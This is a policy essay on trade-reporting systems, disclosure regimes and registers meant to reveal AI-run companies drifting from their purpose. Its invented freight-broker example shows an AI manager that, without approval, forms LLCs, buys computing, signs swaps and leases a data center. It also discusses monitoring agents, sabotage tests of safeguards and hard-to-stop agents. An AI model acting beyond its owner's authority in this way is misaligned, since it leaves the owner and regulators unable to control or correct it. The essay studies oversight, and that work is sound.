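1. The bank files it, because the bank is a dealer. The apartment company files nothing.
2. The bank sends the price and size as soon as its technology allows, and the repository publishes them without names.
3. By the end of the next business day, the bank sends the full record. The rules define 128 fields, such as the parties, the amount, the interest rate and the end date, though no single swap needs all of them.
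4. The repository checks the record for missing or impossible entries and sends back any errors.
5. The bank reports the swap's value every day until it ends. Every 30 days it also compares the repository's list of its open swaps with its own books.

Three codes let a computer sort the records.

| Code | What it identifies | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier | Each party to the trade | 20 characters |
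| Unique product identifier | The type of swap | 12 characters |
| Unique transaction identifier | This one trade | Up to 52 characters |

The entity code links to a public record that can name a parent company but not a human owner. The apartment company's record would show only that a natural person controls it.

### Why nobody could add up the early data

The first reports arrived at the end of 2012. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said in a speech that his staff could not find in the data the "London Whale", the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose swaps had cost the bank about $6 billion the year before. O'Malia explained that the CFTC had told dealers what to report but not in which format, so each of the more than 70 dealers used its own.

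Totals across repositories were even less reliable. If a New York bank and a Paris bank agreed to a $100 million swap, one report could go to an American repository and another to a European one, each with a different trade number. An official who added the two reports would count $200 million. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, concluded that authorities needed common codes for entities, products and trades before they could combine the data.

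The repairs took most of another decade. American dealers began using the CFTC's standard fields and the new trade codes in December 2022, and the product codes in January 2024. Reporting of single-company swaps to SEC-registered repositories began only in November 2021, seven months after Archegos collapsed.

American rules rely on one report per swap. A 2012 European Union law required both parties to report, so that officials could compare the two versions. Reporting began in February 2014, and European regulators found large numbers of reports that disagreed with the other party's report or had no match. Most of these were probably mistakes rather than lies, but a system with only one report per swap would have missed many of them.

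### From the flash crash to the CAT

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. This "flash crash" destroyed nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Judge Brasher's opinion in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). Trading records were scattered among exchanges and brokers, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full account.

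The SEC proposed a single audit trail later that month and in 2012 adopted a rule requiring the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build it together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and the CAT began operating in 2020. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges reported that it was complete in July 2024.

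To see how the system works, suppose an agent at the apartment company tells a broker to buy 10,000 shares of the listed builder.

1. The broker reports the order's arrival, with the time, the terms and a code for the customer.
2. It sends 6,000 shares of the order to an exchange and 4,000 to a second broker, and reports both steps. The exchange and the second broker each report what they received.
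3. The exchange finds a seller for the 6,000 and reports the trade.
4. The second broker finds nobody. The agent cancels the remaining 4,000, and the brokers report the cancellation.
5. All these reports must reach the CAT by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.
6. The CAT's software joins them in what the plan calls a "daisy chain", matching each firm's order number to the next firm's, and gives the whole chain a single number.

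Regulators receive the final chain at 8 a.m. five days after the trade. They used to get a provisional version the day after the trade. To save money, the operators sought to produce that version only when the SEC asks, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), which approved a package of savings with some changes. The CAT records conduct in fine detail but not in real time, so an agent could build a position and sell it before any official saw the linked record.

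### Ten times the data

In 2016 the SEC badly underestimated both the volume of data and the cost.

| | Estimate in 2016 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Cost to build | $37.5 million to $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Cost to run for a year | About $56 million | $249 million in the first budget for 2025, $156 million in the budget for 2026 |

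The 2024 figure averages about 611 billion records a day over 252 trading days. Much of the growth came from options, where the median number of price quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The CAT's cloud bill was $135 million in 2024, or about 88 cents per million records, down from $1.25 two years earlier. These figures exclude what brokers pay to prepare and correct their reports.

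The way the CAT is governed made its costs harder to control. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, and FINRA complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay much of the bill but have no vote. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, adds that the exchanges built the system in a hurry between 2020 and 2024, without significant controls on its total cost.

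### Removing the customers' names

The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail would have stored each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number with their trades. Opponents objected that this would attract hackers and let the government watch millions of people it did not suspect of anything. The SEC gave way in stages, first dropping Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in March 2020. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and provided for the deletion of names already in the system.

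The CAT still gives each customer a code, so an official can follow one customer across several brokers. The official has to ask a broker who the customer is, usually through an older request system called electronic blue sheets. This is a sensible compromise for a system that covers ordinary savers, because the state can study suspicious trading first and identify the trader afterward.

The dispute over the CAT has not ended. In July 2026, a leak of SEC case files led to new calls to remove the remaining identifiers of individual investors from the CAT, as Randall (2026) reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor*. A class action in Texas also disputes the SEC's power to require the CAT at all. In February, the court paused the case until mid-July.

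The January order also removed the names of "authorized traders", the people with permission to trade for an account. This was an unfortunate side effect for the oversight of AI-run organizations, because those names were the item in the CAT most likely to lead an official to a human who was supposed to be in charge.

### Who pays?

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the CAT's costs equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, but let exchanges pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. The Eleventh Circuit struck down the order in July 2025. It held that the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the whole cost, and should not have relied on its 2016 cost estimates when it had actual figures. The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful.

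Citadel then asked for the return of $119 million in fees (Corso, *Citadel Securities Lobbies SEC For $119M CAT Fee Refund*, 2026). In February the SEC declined to immediately stop the operators from spending money they had collected under the old formula (Corso, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*, 2026). A new formula, issued in March 2026, keeps the three equal shares, bars exchanges from creating new fees to pass on their share directly, and ends all billing of brokers after March 31, 2028. The same two opponents sued again, but in July the Eleventh Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the formula while the case continues.

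On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a company it chose, and Congress would fund the system, as Randall explains in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost* (2026). Citadel, FINRA, SIFMA and several exchange companies had already supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by January 25, 2027, and the exchanges will keep running the system until the SEC adopts a final rule.

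Public funding would make one accountable agency responsible for both the CAT's scope and its cost. It would also make the CAT depend on the yearly budget, so a Congress that opposed it could cut its funding without repealing anything.

### What the feed would show about an AI-run company

The apartment company's agents could not leave their trading out of the CAT, because the company's brokers and the exchanges write the reports. If a broker reported sending an order to an exchange and the exchange had no record of it, the software would flag the mismatch. A false report of this kind would escape detection only if both firms made matching false entries. AI agents that prepare their own company's filings could falsify them without a comparable obstacle.

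The feed would also show the change in the business as it happened. A new customer code would appear in the first month, and the number of trades under it would rise each quarter. But new customers start trading every day, and nothing in the CAT would show that this code belonged to a landlord. An official would have to ask the broker for the customer's name, then look up the company's purpose in some other record.

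A separate rule does require high-volume traders to identify themselves to the SEC. It applies to anyone whose purchases and sales of listed securities total at least $20 million in a day or $200 million in a month. An AI trader with only $1 million could reach the daily threshold by buying and selling that amount ten times, so it might have to register while its holdings were still small.

Clock accuracy would matter more with such traders. The SEC's proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two brokers' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. An agent using both brokers could place and cancel orders in less time than that, and regulators could not be sure of the sequence.

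### False alarms and unread data

Software is good at finding conduct with a known pattern. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they fill. The CAT helps detect this because it includes canceled orders, whereas blue sheets show only completed trades. Drift has no such pattern, because a landlord's share trades look like anyone else's.

Suppose a million companies trade and 1,000 of them have drifted. A program flags 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It produces 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is right. If each alarm takes two hours to check, officials need nearly 22,000 hours, or about eleven people working for a year. A national regulator might be able to employ that many, but a false alarm rate of 5 percent would require more than four times as many people.

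Regulators may also fail to use the records they collect. The CFTC could not find the London Whale in its own data, and searches of the federal ownership database fell to eight in one month. The CFTC needed data in a common format, and the ownership database needed investigators with access to it, so more data would not have helped in either case.

Even a perfect record of trades does not show who decided to make them. The order from the apartment company's agent would look the same if the owner had typed it. Since 2018, however, European rules have required investment firms' transaction reports to include a code for the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision, and another for the one that carried it out. Of the rules in force, this one comes closest to giving a public authority a record of which decisions software makes. It would not cover the apartment company's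 agents, because they work for the investment firm's client, not the firm.

### A comparable feed for AI agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses three measures that together resemble trade reporting: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Delaware's draft would require a signed record of every action an AI manager takes, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would have companies sign transactions with registered keys. None of these is yet a standard feed to a regulator, but such a feed would probably contain similar information.

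| What the record must establish | In trade reporting | In a feed for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A code for the customer or legal entity | Codes for the agent, its model and version, and the company responsible |
| What happened | An order, change, cancellation or trade | A payment, contract, new account, hire or purchase of computing |
| What it belongs to | One number for the whole order | A link to the earlier step, including work by other agents |
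| On whose authority | Mostly missing | The instruction behind the action, the agent's limits, and any human approval |
| Who can confirm it | The exchange or the other broker | The bank, supplier or cloud provider on the other side |

Trade reporting lacks the fourth row, which drift makes necessary. When an agent first moved $50,000 from the repair budget to a broker, the log entry would link to the instruction the agent relied on. An official who followed the link would find an order to keep returns steady and no human approval. The bank would report the same payment under the same number, so officials could detect an agent that was not keeping its log by finding a payment with no matching entry from the company.

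If the company's agents logged 50,000 actions a day, storing a year of records would cost about $16 at the CAT's 2024 cloud prices. Agreeing on the format would be much harder, because an agent can do almost anything a clerk can, while a share order has only a handful of possible outcomes. Experience with swap reporting suggests that the regulator should settle the codes before the first report arrives.

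Privacy would be harder still to protect, because the apartment company's agents also read tenants' letters about debts and illness. Chan and colleagues discuss how such monitoring could threaten privacy and give power to whoever holds the data. Under a less intrusive design, modeled on the blue sheets, companies would keep the full log and hand over parts on request. Regulators could combine this with a small daily feed of payments and new grants of authority that excludes the text of messages.

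Neither design would record what the agents stopped doing. The bank can confirm a payment to a broker, but when nobody orders a boiler repair, there is no second party to report the omission.

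## Confidential filing or public disclosure

When the apartment company's agents stop ordering boiler repairs, the tenants are the first to notice, but they could not compare the heating failures with the company's trades, because swap repositories and the Consolidated Audit Trail do not show the public who traded. Anyone can read FARA filings and reports of 5 percent shareholdings, and will be able to read most of the EU's AI register. But Congress and the states limited access to the American ownership database and the summaries of internal AI risks to officials and a few other approved users.

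A confidential report can contain more because the filer has less to fear, but a public report reaches people who know what the organization used to do and would recognize a change.

### Candor and near misses

The best-known argument for confidentiality is that people admit more when the admission will not be used against them. Aviation has tested this the longest. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to collect reports of near misses, but crews were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the next year with its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

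Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent NASA more than two million reports, which it uses to issue safety alerts. Nobody can say how many accidents this prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. NASA also publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, after removing details that could identify the people involved.

The argument changes when an AI agent writes the report because, unlike a pilot, an agent has no license to lose. But an agent instructed to protect its company's reputation might still write a more guarded report for the public than for an official. The baristas at the Stockholm café were in a position more like the pilots'. They saw Mona's odd orders every day and depended on Andon Labs for their jobs, so they might report things confidentially that they would not report publicly.

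### When rivals read the filings

Publication can also help companies more than it helps their customers. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping that buyers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. They attribute the increase to each supplier being able to see whether its rivals were giving secret discounts. AI agents that set prices could read such figures within seconds, so a register of AI-run companies should probably not publish what each one charges its customers.

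### The 2022 ruling on ownership registers

In the most important case on this subject, the court based its decision on the personal safety of owners. A 2018 directive required EU countries to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners, whereas earlier law had required people to show a "legitimate interest". In Luxembourg, the owner of a property company, whom the court called WM, objected that publication would expose the owner's family to kidnapping and blackmail.

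On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the general right of access. It held that the interference with owners' privacy was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), its press release on the case. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Open access lets an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances, and the owner cannot control what they do with copies.
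2. Fighting money laundering is a good enough reason to interfere with privacy, but it is mainly a job for public authorities and banks.
3. Journalists and civil society groups that work on money laundering do have a legitimate interest in the data.
4. Legislators had found "legitimate interest" hard to define, but that difficulty did not justify letting in everybody.

Pearson (2022) wrote in *EU Court of Justice delivers blow to beneficial ownership transparency* that the anti-corruption group Transparency International thought the decision had set back the fight against cross-border corruption "by years". Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

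Investigators could no longer search without already having a suspect. In 2021 Le Monde and its partners had published OpenLux, an investigation based on Luxembourg's register. The official site allowed searches only by company, so Le Monde copied the entries into a database that reporters could search by owner. A reporter who must apply for access and ask about one company at a time cannot easily repeat that work.

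A 2024 directive partly restored access. It gave member states until July 10, 2026, to open their registers to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and civil society groups that work against money laundering. The bodies that run the registers normally have 12 working days to decide on a request. A tenant with a broken boiler would have a weak claim, because the interest has to relate to money laundering, terrorist financing or connected crimes.

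The ruling protects humans' personal data. It has much less bearing on facts about how a company operates, such as which AI systems run it or how much of its income comes from trading. An outsider would learn more about drift from those facts than from the owner's name.

### What publication changed at water utilities and mines

Two studies suggest that publicity improves conduct when the information reaches people who can act on it. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to write yearly reports on contaminants, and the larger ones must mail them to customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Some of that reduction may not be real, because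 utilities take their own samples and can influence the results by taking more.

The Dodd-Frank Act made listed mining companies put their safety records in their financial reports, though the government had already published the same records online. The second study, *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. Since only the place of publication had changed, a yearly letter to the apartment company's tenants might do more than an entry in a database that none of them would think to open.

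Publicity also exposes officials who do nothing. Federal investigators made little use of the ownership database, and outsiders learned this only because GAO can demand agencies' records and publishes its findings. Delaware's draft would exempt the records of its AI company trial from public-records requests, so outsiders could take longer to notice if a committee never read them.

### Redactions in AI safety reports

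AI laws already mix the two approaches. California requires frontier developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but nobody has to approve the redactions. In Illinois, auditors will at least see the unredacted versions.

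Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes to solve this by having outside assessors see the secret material and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants as much of the evidence as possible to be public too. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from speed, cannot join the debate without data. If an assessor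 publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the assessor was rigorous or just friendly. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and notes that METR's report on an earlier incident left out its prompts and code.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions that Anthropic had made in a report on the risk of sabotage by one Claude model. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR concluded that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

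The autumn assessment was harder to share. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's so they could study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, but it could redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster rivals would add to the danger, but it would also justify withholding almost any good evidence on this subject.

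Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but readers could not have known from it how close to two they were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

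### Assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are narrower than those at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

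| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None stated in METR's summary of the terms | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
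| What the assessor may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on results about internal models matters most for AI-run organizations, because a developer may hand much of its own work to a model it never releases. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority will read them, but the public will not.

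Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She said such talks "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

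The best part of these agreements is the assessor's right to describe the limits on its access, and a law could easily include the same right. Readers who know that an assessor asked for internal messages and did not get them can give its conclusions less weight. But a company that entered such an agreement voluntarily can also decline to renew it.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

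Some findings are dangerous to disclose in full. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

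The case for withholding the methods is very strong. The flaws are in the mathematics, so no software patch can fix them. Everyone who relies on the affected systems has to replace those systems. The companies expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will probably take longer.

Secrecy still caused problems. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and people online feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. Conflicting official statements made matters worse. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day that there was no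 immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Outsiders could not tell which statement to rely on. A panel of independent cryptographers with access to the findings could have published one agreed assessment of how urgent the danger was, without describing the attack.

### Designs between secrecy and publication

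A regulator can publish some facts in a filing and keep others confidential, depending on who could use or misuse each one.

| Fact about an AI-run organization | Suitable access |
|---|---|
| Its stated purpose, whether AI makes its daily decisions, and who can stop the agents | Public at once |
| The owner's home address and date of birth | Officials only |
| Large trading positions and planned training runs | Officials at once, the public after a delay |
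| The agents' logs and instructions | Officials on request, and vetted researchers |
| The share of decisions that no human reviewed, and the number of near misses | Officials for each company, the public as yearly totals |

The first two rows amount to a public summary with confidential detail. The summary is more useful if it has to contain figures, because a company that must report "1.97" can't use its own judgment about tone, as it could with "significantly faster."

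Delayed release suits facts that become less useful to rivals over time. If the apartment company had to reveal large swap positions after 45 days, it could finish buying before other investors copied it, and its tenants could still read about the trading well before the eighteen-month change was complete. The law should set the release date in advance, so that anyone who wants more secrecy has to ask for it. For a flaw in cryptography, the date would have to depend on how quickly the most important users replace their systems.

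Logs are too sensitive to publish because they contain tenants' private letters. But researchers could find patterns in them that no single owner can see. The US Census Bureau already lets approved researchers analyze confidential company records in secure facilities, and its staff check the results before release. With similar access to the logs of a thousand landlords, a researcher might discover that agents built on one model tend to move spare cash to brokers.

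Publishing yearly totals conceals each company's figures best when many companies report. If three developers report 12 incidents between them, and two have published their own counts of four and five, anyone can work out that the third had three. With a thousand companies, the total conceals each one's figures, but it also conceals a company that has drifted from its original business. Suppose a thousand landlords of equal size earn nothing from trading, and then one of them comes to earn 90 percent of its revenue that way. The published average would rise from zero to only 0.09 percent.

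## Which disclosures would reveal drift, and how they would be evaded

If one landlord in a thousand had drifted, a published average would not reveal it, so regulators need filings from individual companies. The ten regimes described so far differ most in who files and whether anyone else holds a record that could prove a filing wrong. The table shows each regime as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Who files | Who could contradict the filing | How soon a change shows | Known evasion | In force? |
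|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's draft AI company register | The company's owner, or an agent for the owner | State auditors who read the agent's logs | "Promptly", once the owner or the agent knows | Staying an ordinary LLC | No, still a draft |
| Corporate Transparency Act | The company | Its bank | Within 30 days, if an owner changes | Nominee owners | Only for some foreign companies |
| FARA | The agent of a foreign principal | Inspectors, once the agent has registered | Ten days for a new contract, six months for payments | Not registering | Yes, with little enforcement |
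| Five percent rule | The investor | Its banks and brokers | Five business days | Cash-settled swaps | Yes |
| 2023 order on training runs | The developer or the cluster's owner | Cloud providers, in part | Three months, under the unfinished rule | Splitting a run | No, repealed |
| State frontier AI laws | The developer | Employees, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | 72 hours to 15 days for incidents, about three months for internal use | Not looking for incidents | California now, New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
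| Cloud customer identification | The cloud provider or chip exporter | Other providers | At sign-up | Resellers | Only for customers tied to China and similar countries |
| Power and energy reports | The developer, operator or utility | The utility's meter | Before a new connection, then yearly | Project companies and on-site generators | Partly |
| Chinese and EU AI registers | The system's provider | Inspectors and users | Ten working days in China, no fixed time in the EU | Calling a system low-risk | China now, the EU mostly from December 2027 |
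| Swap and share trading records | Banks, brokers and exchanges | The other side of the trade | One to five days | Few, but officials may not read the data | Yes |

Fast reporting does not reveal drift if the report covers a fact that drift leaves unchanged. For example, an ownership report could arrive within the hour and still name the same owner after the organization has drifted.

### A freight broker that changes its business

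In an invented example, a woman owns a company that finds trucks for businesses with goods to move. It keeps the difference between what the shipper pays and what the trucker charges. Two years ago she handed the daily work to an AI manager, with instructions to raise profits and protect the company from swings in freight rates. She no longer reads its monthly summaries. In one year, the manager takes four steps:

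1. In January it opens four Delaware LLCs to handle different regions.
2. In April it rents 800 H100 chips through an American reseller to forecast freight rates.
3. In July it signs cash-settled swaps with two banks, which give the company the gains and losses on 8 percent of a listed trucking firm. The manager expects the shares to rise when trucks become expensive, which is when brokers' margins shrink.
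4. In October one of the LLCs leases a 60-megawatt data center, uses a little of it for forecasting and rents out the rest.

By the following spring, most of the profit comes from renting out computing power. To free up cash, the company pays its truckers after 90 days instead of 30. Nobody chose these changes, and the owner would object if she knew about them.

Suppose all ten regimes applied, including the draft and the repealed ones. The LLCs' certificates would give little more than their names and registered agents. Four ownership reports would name the same woman, which would at least connect the companies. If the LLCs had registered under Delaware's draft instead, each would have had to state its purpose, and one of those statements would have been inconsistent with the data center. There would be no FARA filing, because no foreign client directs the company's work.

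The cloud provider would see only the reseller. The reseller would have the owner's name but, under the 2024 proposal, would not have to verify an American customer. Egan and Heim want providers to warn a customer who reaches half of a computing threshold. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25 operations, 800 chips at 40 percent utilization would take about a year to trigger the first warning and almost ten years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in the 2023 order and the state laws.

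The swaps would not require a filing under the 5 percent rule. The two banks would report them to a repository within about a day, so officials could find the company's position, but other shareholders could not. The Consolidated Audit Trail would record the banks' purchases of the trucking firm's shares under the banks' own codes.

The data center is too small for the Texas law, which starts at 75 megawatts, but larger than the 50 megawatts FERC suggested to PJM. But a tenant who takes over a running site does not apply for a new connection. The proposed federal energy survey would be more useful, because it would list the LLC as the data center's operator. The site could hold about 34,000 H100s, roughly a third of the cluster size in the 2023 order. Running one job on all of them, it could complete 10^26 operations in about 85 days, but the customer who trained the model, not the broker,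 would have to file the reports.

The AI registers would miss nearly all of this. China might require a filing for the software that assigns loads to truckers. In the EU, a private company that bought its AI manager from someone else would not have to register it.

Suppose a rival broker takes the same four steps in the same months because its owner has studied the market and decided to enter the computing business. Almost all of its records would match the first company's. An official who put together all the records of either company might wonder why a freight broker runs a data center, but the records would give no more reason to question one company than the other. The difference is that the rival's owner approved each step and could reverse it. Of the ten regimes, only Delaware's draft would reliably preserve evidence of this difference, and that evidence would be in logs that officials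 might never open.

### Five disclosures, ranked by what they add

Banks, brokers, utilities and registries already keep a lot of information about a company like this. The list below ranks new disclosures by how much each would add to those records.

| Rank | Disclosure | What the freight broker would report | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who can override or shut down the AI, and when someone last tested it | The owner's name, and no test | The bank and suppliers that take part in a test |
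| 2 | Changes in the authority given to the AI | Four new powers in ten months | Anyone who checks the AI's credentials before dealing with it |
| 3 | Computing the AI bought itself | 800 chips since April, a data center since October | The reseller and the landlord |
| 4 | Assets and entities the AI controls | Four LLCs, the swaps and the lease | Registries, banks and the landlord |
| 5 | Incidents | Probably nothing | Staff and truckers |

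The shutdown test comes first because it would immediately distinguish the two brokers. The rival's owner could report that she had run the test and give the date. The inattentive owner would have to run it herself or admit that nobody had. A good test would involve outsiders. For example, she could revoke the manager's authority to spend money for an hour and have her bank and the reseller confirm that they had refused its orders. She does not yet know that her company has a reseller, so she would have to learn that first.

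Some agents are hard to stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four that act autonomously. Some business platforms can only stop every agent at once, so the owner might be unable to stop the swaps without also stopping the trucks.

A successful test would not prove that the owner would ever use her power, and a paid stand-in could pass it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) suggests a harder test for AI developers. The company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its working environment, then report how often the company's safeguards caught the attempt. Most freight brokers could not afford this, but a company that builds frontier models could.

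The same paper proposes permission lists, which set out what AI systems may do with and without human approval. If the freight broker had to report each change in its list, an official would see the broker's manager gain the power to form companies, buy computing, sign swaps and lease property. Each report could arrive before the manager used the new power. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes registering each agent, along with the documents that define its authority and the legal person who answers for it.

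Permission lists work badly if the first grant is too broad, because an owner who lets her manager do anything profitable has nothing to change later. Permissions that expire would help. Singapore's cybersecurity agency wants organizations to identify their agents with short-lived credentials, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards. A law could do the same for authority, so that the manager's power to sign leases expired after 90 days unless a human renewed it. This disclosure ranks second because an inattentive owner might renew everything without reading it.

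Computing ranks above other assets because it lets an AI manager run more copies of itself and do more work that nobody monitors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests that companies that run agents for customers could flag an agent that uses a lot of computing or starts many other agents, then pause it until they have checked that the user approved, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The seller's invoice can confirm how much computing the freight broker bought, but not whether a human or the AI placed the order, so the filing has to state that.

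A list of assets and entities mostly shows the effects of past drift. It is mainly useful for deciding what the owner's shutdown test has to cover. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that stopping an agent may also require stopping the agents it has created, and that nobody has a reliable way to detect them. If the LLC that leases the data center has its own agents, it might keep operating after the owner stops the manager. Identifiers could link such agents to the original one, though *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that someone could steal the identifiers.

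Incident reports come last because nothing crashed at the freight broker, nobody was hurt, and the manager broke no instruction. Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks, and they miss any AI system that evades detection. Incident reports deserve a higher place at a frontier developer, because other developers could learn from them even if they reveal little about drift. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it let some staff use the model again.

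### The case for watching resources instead

The strongest alternative to this ranking would drop self-reports and rely on what third parties know about money, computing and power. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system needs resources to pursue any goal, and that a copied model can do nothing without computing. Someone has to sell it those resources, and the seller keeps accounts. This approach works even if the company lies or has no human who understands it.

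Self-reporting also has a poor record. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies behind the 30 agents they studied four weeks to correct their entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 stayed blank because the researchers could find no public information.

The rival approach, third-party reporting, is clearly better for overseeing a company that sets out to hide. A country with no records that could pass only one law should probably start with third-party reports. But most countries already have many of these reports, and they could not show the difference between the two freight brokers. A bank can confirm that a company signed a swap, but it may not know whether anyone at the company wanted it.

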